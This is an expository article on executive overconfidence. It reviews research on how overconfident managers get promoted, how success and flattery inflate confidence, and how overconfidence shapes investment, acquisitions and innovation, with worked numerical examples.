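Promotion can favour overconfidence even when the candidates are not overconfident on average. Suppose 100 managers have equal ability, and each judges her own with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. If the board appoints the manager with the highest opinion of herself, she will overrate herself by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, the expected value of the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution.

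| Number of candidates | Expected overrating by the most confident (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Suppose a hundred equally able managers each estimate how much they could add to annual profit, and the standard deviation of their errors is $4 million. If the board picks the manager with the highest estimate, she will expect to add about $10 million more than she can.

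No board chooses on confidence alone. If the board's ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with candidates' errors in judging themselves, the expected overrating falls by half, to about 1.25 standard deviations. Real candidates also differ in ability. If ability varies as much as the errors do, and the board again picks the manager with the highest opinion of herself, she will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations abler than the typical candidate and will overrate herself by the same amount. Confidence is then a useful sign of ability, but a board that relies on it still appoints someone who is too sure of herself.

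### Confidence and status

Experiments in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (Anderson et al., 2012) suggest that people give considerable weight to a candidate's own opinion of herself. In one study, MBA students marked the historical names, events, books and poems they recognized on a list that included some items the researchers had invented. By the end of the term, the students who had claimed to recognize the most invented items had the highest status in their project groups.

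Overconfident people in these experiments spoke more, sounded surer and seemed relaxed, and others took this for competence. Their colleagues did not see them as boastful. In later experiments by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), overconfident people did not clearly lose standing after their group learned how they had actually performed.

However, the participants were students in small groups with little at stake. A board choosing a chief executive usually has years of results to look at, so it should depend less on a candidate's manner.

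### How results can select overconfident managers

Relying on results does not solve the problem if managers can choose how much risk to take. Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor (2008) showed this in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, which models managers competing to become chief executive. Each manager runs a project and chooses how risky to make it, which the board cannot see. The board does not know how able each manager is, so it judges ability by results and promotes the manager with the best one.

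When only the top performer is promoted, every manager has some reason to take more risk, since finishing second wins no more than finishing last, but their dislike of risk holds them back. An overprecise manager underestimates how risky her project is, so she takes more risk than the others. She is more likely to do terribly, but also more likely to do well enough to be promoted.

Suppose that 90 careful managers and ten overprecise ones run projects that earn $5 million on average, with a standard deviation of $1 million for the careful managers and $2 million for the overprecise ones. A careful manager has about a 0.13% chance of earning more than $8 million, compared with 6.7% for an overprecise one. About 85% of results above $8 million will therefore come from the ten overprecise managers, even though they are no more capable than the others.

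In Goel and Thakor's model, the board tries to serve the owners, who may benefit from moderate overconfidence because it offsets a chief executive's caution. Beyond a certain point, overconfidence also leads her to accept bad projects, and an overconfident chief executive spends too little on finding out whether a project is good. The model predicts that boards will dismiss chief executives who are much too timid or much too confident.

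### Boards that want an overconfident leader

*Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014) tested whether large American companies promote overconfident executives. The study covered changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2011, including about 1,900 internal promotions. It measured confidence by how far in the money each executive's vested options were. A typical company had four internal candidates, so each had about a 25% chance of getting the job. An executive whose confidence was one standard deviation higher had a chance of nearly 30%. At very high levels of confidence, the chance appeared to fall again.

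Executives in the same company all face the same share price, so comparing them avoids one weakness of the option-based measure. But an executive who received her options earlier, at a lower price, will still look more confident. The comparison also doesn't directly test Goel and Thakor's model, because option measures reveal little about overprecision.

Banerjee and colleagues find some support for two explanations of why boards might promote overconfident executives. The first is that a board may want someone bold to change a company that has become too cautious. The second is that inattentive directors may mistake luck for skill, or directors who like acquisitions may choose someone who shares their taste. Large, slow-growing, low-risk companies were more likely to promote overconfident executives, and the larger, lower-risk ones gained value afterwards. Overconfident executives were also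 more likely to be promoted where directors sat on many other boards, had strong protection against removal or had approved many acquisitions, but those companies neither gained nor lost value significantly.

On average, overconfident appointees were about as good for shareholders as other appointees, so appointing one is not always a mistake. But in the successful cases, the directors chose an overconfident chief executive to suit a particular job, and they could replace that person when the job changed or the plan failed.

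### Whether overconfident founders fail and leave

Half of American startups founded between 1976 and 2001 were gone within four years, and 70% had failed by their tenth year, according to figures in Åstebro and colleagues. If overconfident founders fail more often than others, they should become rarer among the companies that survive.

Greater willingness to take risks helps overconfident people in the promotion contest, but the best evidence that Åstebro and colleagues describe does not support the idea that it also helps entrepreneurs at the very top. Dawson and colleagues used a British household survey to compare employees' expected earnings with their actual earnings, then followed those who became self-employed. The optimists earned less than the pessimists, and the difference was largest among the highest earners. Most self-employed people run small businesses, however, so this may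 not apply to founders backed by venture capital.

Optimistic founders may also take longer to quit. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (2026) presents a model in which all entrepreneurs have the same real prospects, but each believes her own project is special and that the others are deluded about theirs. The more optimistic they are, the larger the setback they will accept before they give up. Their persistence raises total output and makes results more unequal. The model does not cover cases like that of the Canadian inventors, whose advisers could often tell which ideas were poor, because it assumes that all projects start out equally good.

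How long a founder can persist depends on whose money she is spending. An inventor who lives on her savings must stop when they run out, but a founder with rich investors or a profitable main business can go on for years, especially if the board cannot dismiss her.

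## How success, fame and flattery add to confidence

A chief executive who starts with an accurate view of her own judgement can become overconfident in office. Good results, public praise and agreement from colleagues encourage her to think well of herself, even when the results came from luck and the colleagues agree because they want promotion.

### Taking credit for luck

Self-serving attribution, or self-attribution bias, is the tendency to credit successes to one's own ability and blame failures on bad luck or other people. Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to be Overconfident*, modelled its effect on a stock trader who has to judge his own ability from his results. He revises his opinion of himself by the right amount after a failure, but after a success he gives too much weight to the possibility that he is highly able.

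The same rule applies to a chief executive. Suppose able executives succeed in 60% of their big decisions and ordinary ones in 40%, and she starts out thinking she is equally likely to be able or ordinary. Each success should multiply the odds that she is able by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and each failure should divide them by 1.5. After two successes and two failures, she should be back at 50%. If she multiplies the odds by an extra 1.5 after each success, she will be 69% sure that she is able, although her record is no evidence either way.

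The table is for an ordinary executive who succeeds exactly 40% of the time. It shows how likely she thinks it is that she is able if she has no bias, a mild bias (an extra factor of 1.1 after each success) or a strong bias (an extra factor of 1.5).

| Decisions so far | No bias | Mild bias | Strong bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 16% | 30% | 84% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 1% | over 99.9% |

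With the mild bias, her error grows from about 5 percentage points to 13, then shrinks to 1 as failures accumulate. Gervais and Odean predict that traders' overconfidence will likewise rise early in their careers and fall later. With the strong bias, she never learns, because she gains more confidence from four successes than she loses from six failures.

A trader might make a hundred trades in a few months, while a chief executive may make only a handful of large acquisitions in her career. So even a mildly biased chief executive could be overconfident for her whole time in office, because she has too few results to learn from.

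More feedback may not help much either. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed in repeated high-stakes tournaments and learned each time how they had done relative to the others. They still made overconfident predictions about the next round. They also remembered their past results as better than they were, and those whose memories were more inflated tended to be more overconfident. The calculation above assumes that the executive counts her failures correctly, which she may not do if her memory is similarly biased.

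People can also influence which of their successes and failures get counted. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) found that customers of a Dutch bank who more often sold investments at a gain were overconfident about their investing ability. The same happened in experiments, where participants then took more risk. An investor who sells winners and keeps losers builds up a history of profitable sales, even if the portfolio as a whole loses money. An executive can similarly put off an official failure by keeping a failing project open.

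### First and later acquisitions

If success breeds overconfidence, chief executives should do worse on later acquisitions than on their first. *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (Billett and Qian, 2008) tested this on the acquisition histories of American chief executives, using deals between public companies up to 2002. On average, the bidder's shares did not react to a chief executive's first deal. For later deals, according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*, the average announcement return was −1.5%, or a loss of $150 million for a bidder worth $10 billion.

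Chief executives were more likely to make another acquisition if their earlier deals had done well, but the later deals lost value even for those with good records. They also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before first ones. Billett and Qian think these purchases count against self-interest as the explanation, since a manager who expected a deal to hurt the company would be unlikely to buy its shares beforehand.

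The decline may have other causes. A sensible acquirer buys the best target first, so later targets will be worse. Richard Roll, who proposed the hubris hypothesis, showed with Aktas and de Bodt in *Learning, Hubris and Corporate Serial Acquisitions* (2009) that announcement returns can also fall from deal to deal simply because a rational chief executive is learning. Suppose a target is worth $100 million to her. If she is unsure of her valuation, she might bid only $90 million to be safe. By her fifth deal she is better at valuing companies and bids $97 million for a similar target, which wins more contests but leaves her shareholders a gain of $3 million instead of $10 million.

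This explains a smaller gain but not a loss, since a rational bidder who serves her shareholders should not expect to pay more than the target is worth. Running out of good targets also explains only a smaller gain, because she could stop buying. Billett and Qian also find that investors anticipate some later deals from the chief executive's history, so the share price already reflects part of the effect before the announcement. If anything, this should make the measured loss too small.

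Still, a fall in the bidder's share price reflects only investors' first guess about a deal, and finance researchers disagree about how well it predicts the outcome. The price may also fall because the bidder is paying in new shares, which investors often take as a sign that its shares are overpriced.

Petmezas and Doukas, in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, also report evidence that overconfidence grows out of self-attribution. But one of their two measures of overconfidence is the number of deals a manager has already made, which doesn't distinguish overconfidence from other reasons later deals might be worse.

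Newswise reports that Billett and Qian compare a successful acquisition to correctly calling a coin flip, because some acquirers' shares later did well and others badly. But skilled managers would have mixed results too, and other research on acquirers has found differences in skill between chief executives. Executives who take some credit for a good deal may therefore deserve it. The evidence for overconfidence is that their later deals lose money on average and they seem not to expect it.

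### What happens after an award

Business magazines give awards such as "manager of the year", which can make a chief executive famous almost overnight. Malmendier and Tate's *Superstar CEOs* (2009) uses these awards to study how a chief executive's fame affects the company. Shareholders didn't design the awards and the media mostly run them, so there is no particular reason to expect them to serve shareholders.

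Magazines tend to give awards to chief executives who have just had excellent years. Such years are partly luck, so the winners' companies would probably do worse afterwards even without the prize, and comparing a company before and after the award would be misleading. Malmendier and Tate therefore used a statistical model to estimate each chief executive's chance of winning from characteristics of the executive and the company, and matched each winner with a non-winner whose estimated chance was almost the same. The non-winners should have been about as lucky beforehand, so their results should fall by about as much as the winners' would have without the prize.

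Over the three years after the award, shares in the winners' companies returned roughly 15% to 26% less than shares in their matches' companies, depending on the method. Meanwhile, the winners' pay rose, both in absolute terms and relative to the other top executives at their companies. They took more seats on other companies' boards and wrote more books. Earnings management, the practice of adjusting accounts to make profits look better or smoother, also became more common. All these effects were strongest at companies with weak corporate governance, where shareholders have less power over managers.

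The matching accounts only for factors the researchers could observe. If magazines were drawn to companies whose shares were already overhyped, those shares could have fallen without any change in the chief executive. But overhype would not easily explain the extra board seats and the books.

It is less clear that the winners became overconfident. The study measures their status, not their beliefs, and a chief executive who is often away on other companies' business may neglect her own company. One who manages earnings probably knows that the true figures are disappointing, so earnings management looks more like an agency problem than a sincere error. Fame may have given the winners more power to do what they already wanted. Overconfidence more easily explains why chief executives praised by the press also tend to pay higher takeover premiums.

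### Flattery and agreement

A famous chief executive also hears more praise at work. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) argues that chief executives with high status attract more flattery and opinion conformity from managers and directors. Opinion conformity means voicing agreement with the chief executive's views whatever one privately thinks.

According to Social Science Space, when asked, chief executives' colleagues and close subordinates admitted to an average of 3.64 compliments in twelve months that slightly exaggerated the executive's insight into strategy. People probably forget some of their flattery, or would rather not admit it, so the true number may be higher.

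Roberto (2012) describes research in which chief executives who received more flattery had a higher opinion of their own ability, and those with a higher opinion of themselves were less likely to change strategy when results were poor. The research found no direct link between flattery and company performance, so flattery may do little harm until a strategy stops working and the chief executive trusts her own judgement too much to abandon it.

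Henretty (2012) reports in *Mirror, mirror*, from an interview with Stern, that boards of underperforming companies were up to 64% more likely to dismiss chief executives who had been heavily flattered. If boards normally dismissed 5 in 100 chief executives of such companies, they would dismiss up to about 8 in 100 of the heavily flattered ones. Flattery might not have caused the whole difference, because chief executives who already think highly of themselves may reward flatterers and discourage anyone who disagrees.

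Directors are supposed to judge the chief executive independently, but flattery can affect who becomes a director. Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010) describes research by Stern and Westphal, which found that executives who flattered subtly and conformed to others' opinions were more likely to gain board seats at other companies. Some boards may therefore include people who got there partly by being agreeable.

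Flatterers are not necessarily loyal. In research described by INSEAD Knowledge, Keeves, Westphal and McDonald found that managers quickly come to resent a chief executive they flatter. One possible example is Al Dunlap, an American chief executive who had to compensate defrauded investors after a court case. He had a reputation for intimidating managers, who may have thought it safest to flatter him, but they were quick to help investigators once he was in trouble. A leader in his position may learn what colleagues really think only when it is too late to change course.

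Colleagues can also agree with the chief executive because they are overconfident too. Malmendier, Pezone and Zheng find in *Managerial Duties and Managerial Biases* that overconfident chief executives tend to hire overconfident finance chiefs when they get the chance. The finance chief's beliefs affect how the company raises money more than the chief executive's do. Honest advice from an overconfident finance chief is not enough to correct the chief executive's overconfidence.

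### Hubris syndrome

In *Hubris Syndrome* (2009), David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson suggest that power itself can cause a personality disorder. They say it appears after a leader has held great power for some years, usually with much success and few constraints, and normally fades when the leader loses power.

Owen and Davidson list 14 symptoms of hubris syndrome, including contempt for other people's advice. Seven also belong to narcissistic personality disorder. Five are supposed to be unique to hubris syndrome, including identifying oneself with the nation or organisation and an unshakeable belief that history or God will vindicate one's decisions. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, at least one of them from these five. Owen and Davidson reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and concluded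 that George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair had the syndrome.

The evidence for this is thin. Owen and Davidson relied mainly on biographies and public records, and knew how each leader's career had ended. Calling a chief executive overconfident after a merger has failed has the same weakness. Owen was also not a detached observer, since he led a party that opposed Thatcher's government. Leaders who behaved just as arrogantly and succeeded may have escaped the label. The syndrome does not appear as a diagnosis in the main psychiatric manuals. Half of its symptoms are taken from narcissistic personality disorder, so it may largely be a new name for narcissism in powerful people.

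The claim that power changes people is surprising because narcissism is supposed to be fairly stable. A politician who seems to become arrogant in office may always have been arrogant but hidden it while she needed other people's approval. To find out whether power changes people, researchers would have to assess the same people before and after they gained it.

Experiments provide a limited version of this test, since a researcher can decide at random who feels powerful. In *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012), Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues did this by, for example, asking some people to recall a time when they had power over someone else. These people then made more overconfident decisions and lost money as a result. Power therefore probably raises confidence, at least briefly, but short laboratory experiments are not evidence of a lasting disorder.

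### Time in office and the threat of dismissal

The learning model predicts that leaders whose bias is mild and who face many clear results will not simply become more overconfident the longer they stay. Most chief executives see few clear results, though, and the threat of dismissal affects which ones they see. Suppose 1,000 equally able chief executives each have a good or bad year on the toss of a coin, and boards dismiss anyone who has a bad year. After five years about 31 remain, all with perfect records due entirely to luck. Real boards are far more patient, but long-serving hired chief executives will still tend to have had better luck than average.

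A controlling founder can survive bad years and learn from them, which is an advantage of founder control if the founder accepts that the years were bad. But without a board that can close a failing project, the founder can keep it going and put off admitting the failure, much as an investor holds on to a losing share.

Colleagues probably agree with a leader more the longer she stays, because she appoints more of the people around her. They should also agree more when nobody can dismiss her. A manager at an ordinary company who contradicts the chief executive may outlast her and even get credit for having been right. At a company with a controlling founder, the manager's career depends on the founder's opinion for as long as the manager works there, and the directors may owe the founder their seats.

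The dismissals Stern described harmed the chief executives, but they also ended strategies that the executives would not give up.

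## Overconfidence in investment and acquisitions

An overconfident chief executive overrates both the company she already runs and her new projects, so she does not always invest too much. Malmendier and Tate model how these two mistakes interact when the company can pay in cash and when it has to sell new shares.

### One project, two ways to pay

Suppose a company is worth $100 million and its chief executive thinks it is worth $125 million. She is considering a project that costs $20 million and will be worth $18 million, but she expects it to be worth $23 million. If the company has $20 million in spare cash, she goes ahead, expecting the shareholders to gain $3 million, and they lose $2 million instead.

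If the company has no spare cash, she has to sell new shares to raise the $20 million. The company will be worth $118 million with the project, so investors who value it correctly will want 20/118 of it, or 16.9%, for their money. The existing shareholders keep the other 83.1%. The chief executive thinks the company will be worth $148 million, which would make their 83.1% worth $122.9 million. She believes they already have $125 million, so she turns the project down. Because she overvalues the existing shares, the shareholders avoid a loss on a project that she also overvalues.

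More generally, let *V* and *P* be the true values of the company and the project, *V*′ and *P*′ her estimates, and *I* the cost. She will sell shares to pay for the project only if

(*V*′ + *P*′) × (1 − *I* / (*V* + *P*)) > *V*′.

The left side is what she thinks the existing shareholders will own afterwards. If a chief executive's estimates are right, the condition reduces to *P* > *I*, so she accepts any project worth more than it costs, however she pays for it.

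The same reluctance can stop a good project. Suppose another project also costs $20 million and will be worth $22 million, but she expects it to be worth $24 million. She would pay for it in cash but won't sell shares to fund it.

| Project | Paid with | What she thinks existing shareholders will have | What they will really have | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $18m, she thinks $23m | Cash | $128m | $98m | Invests |
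| Worth $18m, she thinks $23m | New shares | $122.9m | $98m | Refuses |
| Worth $22m, she thinks $24m | Cash | $129m | $102m | Invests |
| Worth $22m, she thinks $24m | New shares | $124.6m | $102m | Refuses |

An overconfident CEO who has to sell shares to fund new projects still invests somewhat too much if she overrates those projects by a larger percentage than the existing company, though less than she would with cash. If she overrates the company more, she may invest too little.

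Safe debt causes no such disagreement, because the lender gets back a fixed sum whatever the company is worth. So she uses cash and safe loans first and sells shares last. A riskier loan looks too expensive to her, since the interest rate compensates for a risk of default that she thinks is tiny. The model therefore predicts that investment will follow cash flow more closely under overconfident chief executives, especially at companies that cannot borrow much more.

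### Does investment follow cash?

Malmendier and Tate (2005) tested these predictions on 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They measured how closely each company's capital spending followed its cash flow (profit plus depreciation), controlling for the ratio of its market value to the book value of its assets, a rough measure of how good its opportunities were. Chief executives who had repeatedly kept valuable stock options instead of exercising them invested about 23 cents more of each extra dollar of cash flow than those who had the same chance and exercised theirs.

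They then used the Longholder measure and divided the companies into five groups by how much they depended on new shares for funding. Longholders differed significantly from other chief executives only in the most dependent group, where the gap was about 50 cents. Sorting the companies by age, size, dividends or credit rating gave a similar pattern, but the results for size and credit rating were not statistically significant.

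When Malmendier and Tate separated out the executives who had lost money by keeping at least one option, the gap was still about 24 cents. These executives seem not to have had inside information, so that also does not seem to explain the link between keeping options and investing spare cash. Self-interest does not explain why they kept their own money in the company. *Does Overconfidence Affect Corporate Investment?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) adds evidence linking investment decisions to how the press portrayed the chief executive.

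Companies often have more cash when their prospects are good, and the test controls for prospects only roughly, through the market-to-book ratio. Better measures of overconfidence cannot fix this problem. Economists have also long disagreed about how to interpret a close link between investment and cash flow.

### The update to 1997–2012

Malmendier and Tate repeated the test in 2015 with 2,341 companies, covering 1997 to 2012. Longholders again invested more of each extra dollar of cash flow, but the difference was only 1.2 cents. It rose to 2 cents when the comparison was between different chief executives of the same company. The first study's estimates for Longholders had been between about 13 and 24 cents. Malmendier and Tate note that cash flow had come to matter much less for investment in general, and they leave open whether financial markets, chief executives' choices or a fault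 in the statistical method explains the change.

As the model predicts, the effect appeared at companies that cannot borrow cheaply. The difference was 1.9 cents, or 4.6 cents in the stricter comparison, at companies without an investment-grade credit rating and about zero at companies with one.

However, the result depended on two choices. First, Malmendier and Tate compared each year's investment with the previous year's cash flow. When they used cash flow from the same year, as they had in 2005, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Second, they identified Longholders from executives' exercise reports. When they used companies' published option lists, which start in 2006, they found no significant effect. They suggest that nearly all companies' investment depended on cash during the recession, which would hide any difference between chief executives. They may be right,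 but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and an effect this small is hard to trust when it appears in only one of the two sources.

### The 2007 credit shock

A sudden rise in borrowing costs allowed a cleaner test. In August 2007, problems with American mortgages spread to the market for company bonds. By early 2008, the extra interest companies paid on their bonds had risen from roughly 1% to nearly 3% for those with good credit ratings, and from about 3% to between 7% and 8% for riskier ones. Companies that happened to have a lot of long-term debt due in 2008 had to refinance it at these higher rates or find the money elsewhere. Companies usually fix these dates years ahead, so the dates are unlikely to depend on how good their prospects looked in 2007.

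Malmendier and Tate compared investment in the first three quarters of 2007 and 2008 at companies with at least 30% of their long-term debt falling due. There were 33 such companies in the version that uses executives' reports of their option exercises. Those with Longholder chief executives cut quarterly investment from about 7.1% of capital to 5.0%, while the others raised theirs from about 6.0% to 6.8%. This fits the model, since an overconfident chief executive should be especially unwilling to pay an interest rate she thinks overstates the risk.

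In this version, the difference almost disappeared when Malmendier and Tate included all 95 companies with at least 15% of their debt falling due. Using the published option lists, which had shown no significant difference in the larger test, they found one at every threshold from 15% to 30%. The groups are small, and most of the results are significant only at the 10% level. Still, the gap widened steadily as the companies' exposure to the shock grew, as it should if the cost of borrowing was the cause.

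None of these tests shows whether the investment was wasteful, because nobody knows how much each company should have invested. The companies that cut back in 2008 may have given up good projects or bad ones. Acquisitions are easier to judge, since investors react to each deal when the company announces it.

### How often Longholders buy, and how investors react

In *Who Makes Acquisitions*, Malmendier and Tate studied 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, excluding deals worth less than 5% of the buyer's value. Longholders completed at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in office (108 of 662), compared with 11% (343 of 3,249) for other chief executives. The odds of making an acquisition in a given year (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 65% higher for Longholders.

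Some companies may buy others more often whoever runs them, so Malmendier and Tate also compared different chief executives of the same company. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never kept an option until it expired and made no acquisitions in his four years in the data. His successor, Reuben Mark, kept some options until they expired and made four acquisitions in eleven years. Across the sample, Longholders still made acquisitions more often than other chief executives of the same company.

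Longholders who would usually have done better by exercising their options a year earlier made significantly more acquisitions than other chief executives, while Longholders who had usually gained by waiting did not. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but inside information would produce the opposite pattern.

Investors reacted worse to Longholders' bids. Over the three days around the announcement, the bidder's shares fell by an average of 90 basis points (hundredths of a percent) relative to the market when a Longholder made the bid, compared with 12 when another chief executive did. The gap grew from 78 to 112 basis points after Malmendier and Tate allowed for the method of payment, the chief executive's shareholding and the size of the board, among other things. Longholders were 10.8% of the chief executives and made about 23% of the bids, but accounted for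 44% of the value that buyers' shareholders lost. A Longholder's bid cost shareholders on average $7.7 million more than another chief executive's, a modest sum for a large company.

Investors' distrust of bids paid for in shares cannot easily explain the gap, because there was also a gap in deals paid for with cash or borrowed money. In those deals, the bidding company's shares fell by 32 basis points when its chief executive was a Longholder and rose by 70 basis points when not. The fall was not statistically significant, and there were only 78 such Longholder bids.

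The looser 67% rule gave less reliable results. The measured market reaction to bids by executives it classified as overconfident depended on how many days Malmendier and Tate counted and whether they included failed bids.

### Cash, diversification and a test in South Africa

The model's clearest prediction about acquisitions is that overconfident chief executives will make more of them when they do not need outside money. *CEO Overconfidence, Corporate Investment, and the Market's Reaction* (2005), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the effect as strong in companies that depend least on new shares and absent in those that depend on them most.

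The figures in Malmendier and Tate's later draft are less decisive. At companies with unusually large cash reserves, Longholders' odds of making an acquisition were about twice those of other chief executives, and at the remaining companies they were 55% higher. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Comparing companies that depended least and most on new shares gave a larger difference, but it was not significant either. So there is good evidence that Longholders buy more often, but only suggestive evidence that spare cash is the reason.

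Longholders' odds of buying a company in a different industry were about two and a half times those of other chief executives. Investors tend to dislike such deals, and several studies find that they reduce value, though other researchers dispute this. Longholders' odds of buying within their own industry were about two thirds higher, but that increase was not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was not significant either.

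A newer study found the opposite preference. In *Exploring Chief Executive Officer Overconfidence and Merger and Acquisition Deal Characteristics*, de Vries and Viviers examined 119 deals by listed South African companies between 2016 and 2023. They expected overconfident chief executives to favour diversifying deals, but these executives preferred to buy companies in related businesses. As in the American data, they did complete significantly more deals during their time in office. This may partly reflect longer tenure, because a chief executive usually has to stay for years before she can hold an option to expiry, and Malmendier and Tate found that Longholders tended to have longer tenures. De Vries and Viviers describe the evidence from developed markets as mixed. Frequent buying therefore seems to be a more general effect of overconfidence than a preference for diversifying deals.

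### What buyers pay

Hayward and Hambrick (1997) compared the premiums over market price paid in 106 large acquisitions with signs of hubris in the buyers' chief executives. Premiums were higher when the buyer had recently done well, when the press had recently praised its chief executive, and when the chief executive scored higher on a measure of self-importance. These links were stronger at companies where many directors were insiders or the chief executive also chaired the board. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and they lost more where the premiums and the signs of hubris were greater.

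Malmendier and Tate call such measures of hubris indirect. Recent success and praise do not show what a chief executive believes about a particular target. A successful company also has more money to spend, and a self-serving manager with an undemanding board would overpay even without hubris. A high premium could be justified if the chief executive could run the target much better than its present managers, but then the acquirer's shareholders should not lose more as the signs of hubris increase.

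The seller's overconfidence matters as well, because it can drive off careful buyers and leave only overconfident ones. *It Takes Two to Tango* (John, Liu and Taffler, 2010) examines deals in which the chief executives of both companies are overconfident, a combination it calls a "perfect storm". Suppose a target has a market value of $100 million and is worth $110 million to any buyer. Its chief executive thinks it is worth $130 million and persuades the board to refuse anything less. A careful buyer will walk away, but one who thinks the target is worth $140 million may agree to pay $135 million and lose $25 million.

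### When investors are just as hopeful

In the worked example, new investors stopped the bad project because they valued the company at $100 million, while its chief executive valued it at $125 million. If the investors shared her opinion of both the company and the project, they would accept a 13.5% stake (20/148) for their $20 million. She would calculate that the existing shareholders would have $128 million, the same as if she had paid in cash, and would go ahead.

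The project still loses $2 million. The new investors lose $4.1 million, because the stake they bought for $20 million is worth only $15.9 million, and the existing shareholders gain $2.1 million by selling overpriced shares. If the new investors are even more optimistic than the chief executive, she will prefer selling shares to spending cash. Outside finance therefore restrains an overconfident leader only when the outsiders are less optimistic than she is.

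Malmendier and Tate expect the gap between an overconfident chief executive's view of her company and investors' view to vary over time, because she always thinks too highly of it while investors are sometimes too hopeful and sometimes too gloomy. They summarize work by Baker and Wurgler showing that companies tend to sell more shares relative to debt just before periods of low market returns, which suggests that companies raise a lot of money when investors are too hopeful.

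The way Longholders paid for acquisitions fits this account. Malmendier and Tate found that when the market valued a company below the norm for its industry, Longholders' odds of paying entirely in cash were roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times those of other chief executives. When the market valued the company more highly, Longholders showed no special preference for cash.

Lenders may be harder to persuade, since they share in the losses if a plan fails but earn only their interest if it succeeds. Malmendier and Tate report that Sunder, Sunder and Tan studied covenants, the conditions lenders write into loan contracts, and found signs that lenders recognize managers' biases.

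A chief executive can also avoid asking outsiders for money by having the company keep more of its profits. Deshmukh, Goel and Howe found that companies with overconfident chief executives generally pay smaller dividends. Shareholders who want larger dividends can usually elect directors who will pay them, but if a founder controls the company, they need the founder's agreement.

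## Overconfidence, innovation and firm value

Overconfident chief executives may make poor acquisitions but still be good at getting new products invented. Most research projects carry a real risk of failure, and an executive who dwells on that risk may never fund them. Economists have therefore looked for benefits of overconfidence in patents, research spending and firm value.

### Innovation as a bet on one's own ability

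Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, base their model on the chief executive's career rather than the shareholders' interests. Neither she nor the market knows whether she is suited to her industry. If she sticks to the established business, nobody learns anything about her. If she tries something new and succeeds, her reputation and pay rise. If she fails, she moves to another industry, at some cost, and starts again.

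Suppose a suited chief executive is worth $10 million and an unsuited one is worth nothing. A chief executive thought equally likely to be either is paid $5 million in the market. An innovation succeeds 50% of the time under a suited chief executive and 25% of the time under an unsuited one. After a success, the estimated chance that she is suited is two-thirds, and her market pay rises to $6.7 million. After a failure, she earns $4.5 million elsewhere.

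A chief executive who shares the market's opinion of her expects innovating to raise her pay by $0.31 million on average, while one who is 80% sure that she is suited expects a rise of $0.48 million. Innovating also takes effort, and the overconfident chief executive will accept more of it.

Galasso and Simcoe assume that competition hurts unsuited executives most, because they rarely beat strong rivals to a patent. Success against competition is therefore stronger evidence that an executive is suited to the role. The table shows what happens if competition cuts an unsuited executive's chance of success from 25% to 10%.

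| Competition | Pay after a success | Rise an accurate chief executive expects | Rise an overconfident one expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $6.7m | $0.31m | $0.48m |
| Strong | $8.3m | $0.65m | $1.11m |

The gap between the two executives grows from $0.16 million to $0.46 million, so the model predicts that overconfidence will matter most in competitive industries. This prediction depends on the assumption about unsuited executives. If competition cuts everyone's chances by the same proportion, the gap shrinks instead, although Galasso and Simcoe show that even then only overconfident executives innovate above some level of competition.

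### Patents at large American companies

Galasso and Simcoe tested the model on 290 large American companies and their 627 chief executives between 1980 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting how often later patents cited the ones each company applied for in a given year, since important inventions tend to attract more citations. They used the 67% rule to identify overconfidence because only 23 Longholders in their data ran companies that obtained patents. Under this rule, they classed 168 chief executives as overconfident and 136 as not. They could not classify the other 323, who had served too briefly or whose companies' share prices had not risen enough.

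Companies with overconfident chief executives had about twice as many citation-weighted patents as the others. The difference fell to 48% when Galasso and Simcoe accounted for how much each company had patented before the study began, and to 28% when they also accounted for its size and past research spending, and the chief executive's age and time in office. Overconfident chief executives spent about 18% more on research. They also got about 20% more patents for a given amount of past research, and each patent received about 20% more citations.

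As the model predicts, the effect was larger in industries with low profit margins, which Galasso and Simcoe take as a sign of competition. Their estimates imply that overconfident chief executives had about 59% more citation-weighted patents in an industry with a 6% margin, 26% more at the average margin of 11%, and no more at 16%. These executives tended to build on their companies' own earlier patents in high-margin industries and were more likely to try something new in low-margin ones.

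The effect also depended on the chief executive's power. It was about 42 percentage points larger for those who were also chairman and president, and small and statistically insignificant for the rest. This is some evidence for concentrated control, because overconfident leaders seem to need freedom to change a company's direction. But most of these chief executives were not controlling founders, and their boards could still dismiss them.

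Innovative companies might simply prefer confident leaders. To check this, Galasso and Simcoe looked at 28 companies that replaced a chief executive with an overconfident one, including Intel, where Andrew Grove took over in 1987, and Colgate-Palmolive under Reuben Mark. Citation-weighted patents rose 55% more after these changes than when the new chief executive was not overconfident, and there was no clear upward trend beforehand.

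However, the increase began in the year the new chief executive arrived. Research usually takes longer than that, so the predecessor may deserve some of the credit. The new chief executive may also have decided to patent inventions that the company would previously have kept secret, though that would not easily explain why citations per patent also rose.

Galasso and Simcoe also found that patenting was higher only after a chief executive had kept options that met the 67% rule. They take this as evidence that innovation was not causing the overconfidence. But promising research could raise the share price enough for a chief executive to meet the rule before that research produces patents, and their main comparison does not control for past share returns.

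### The gain in innovative industries

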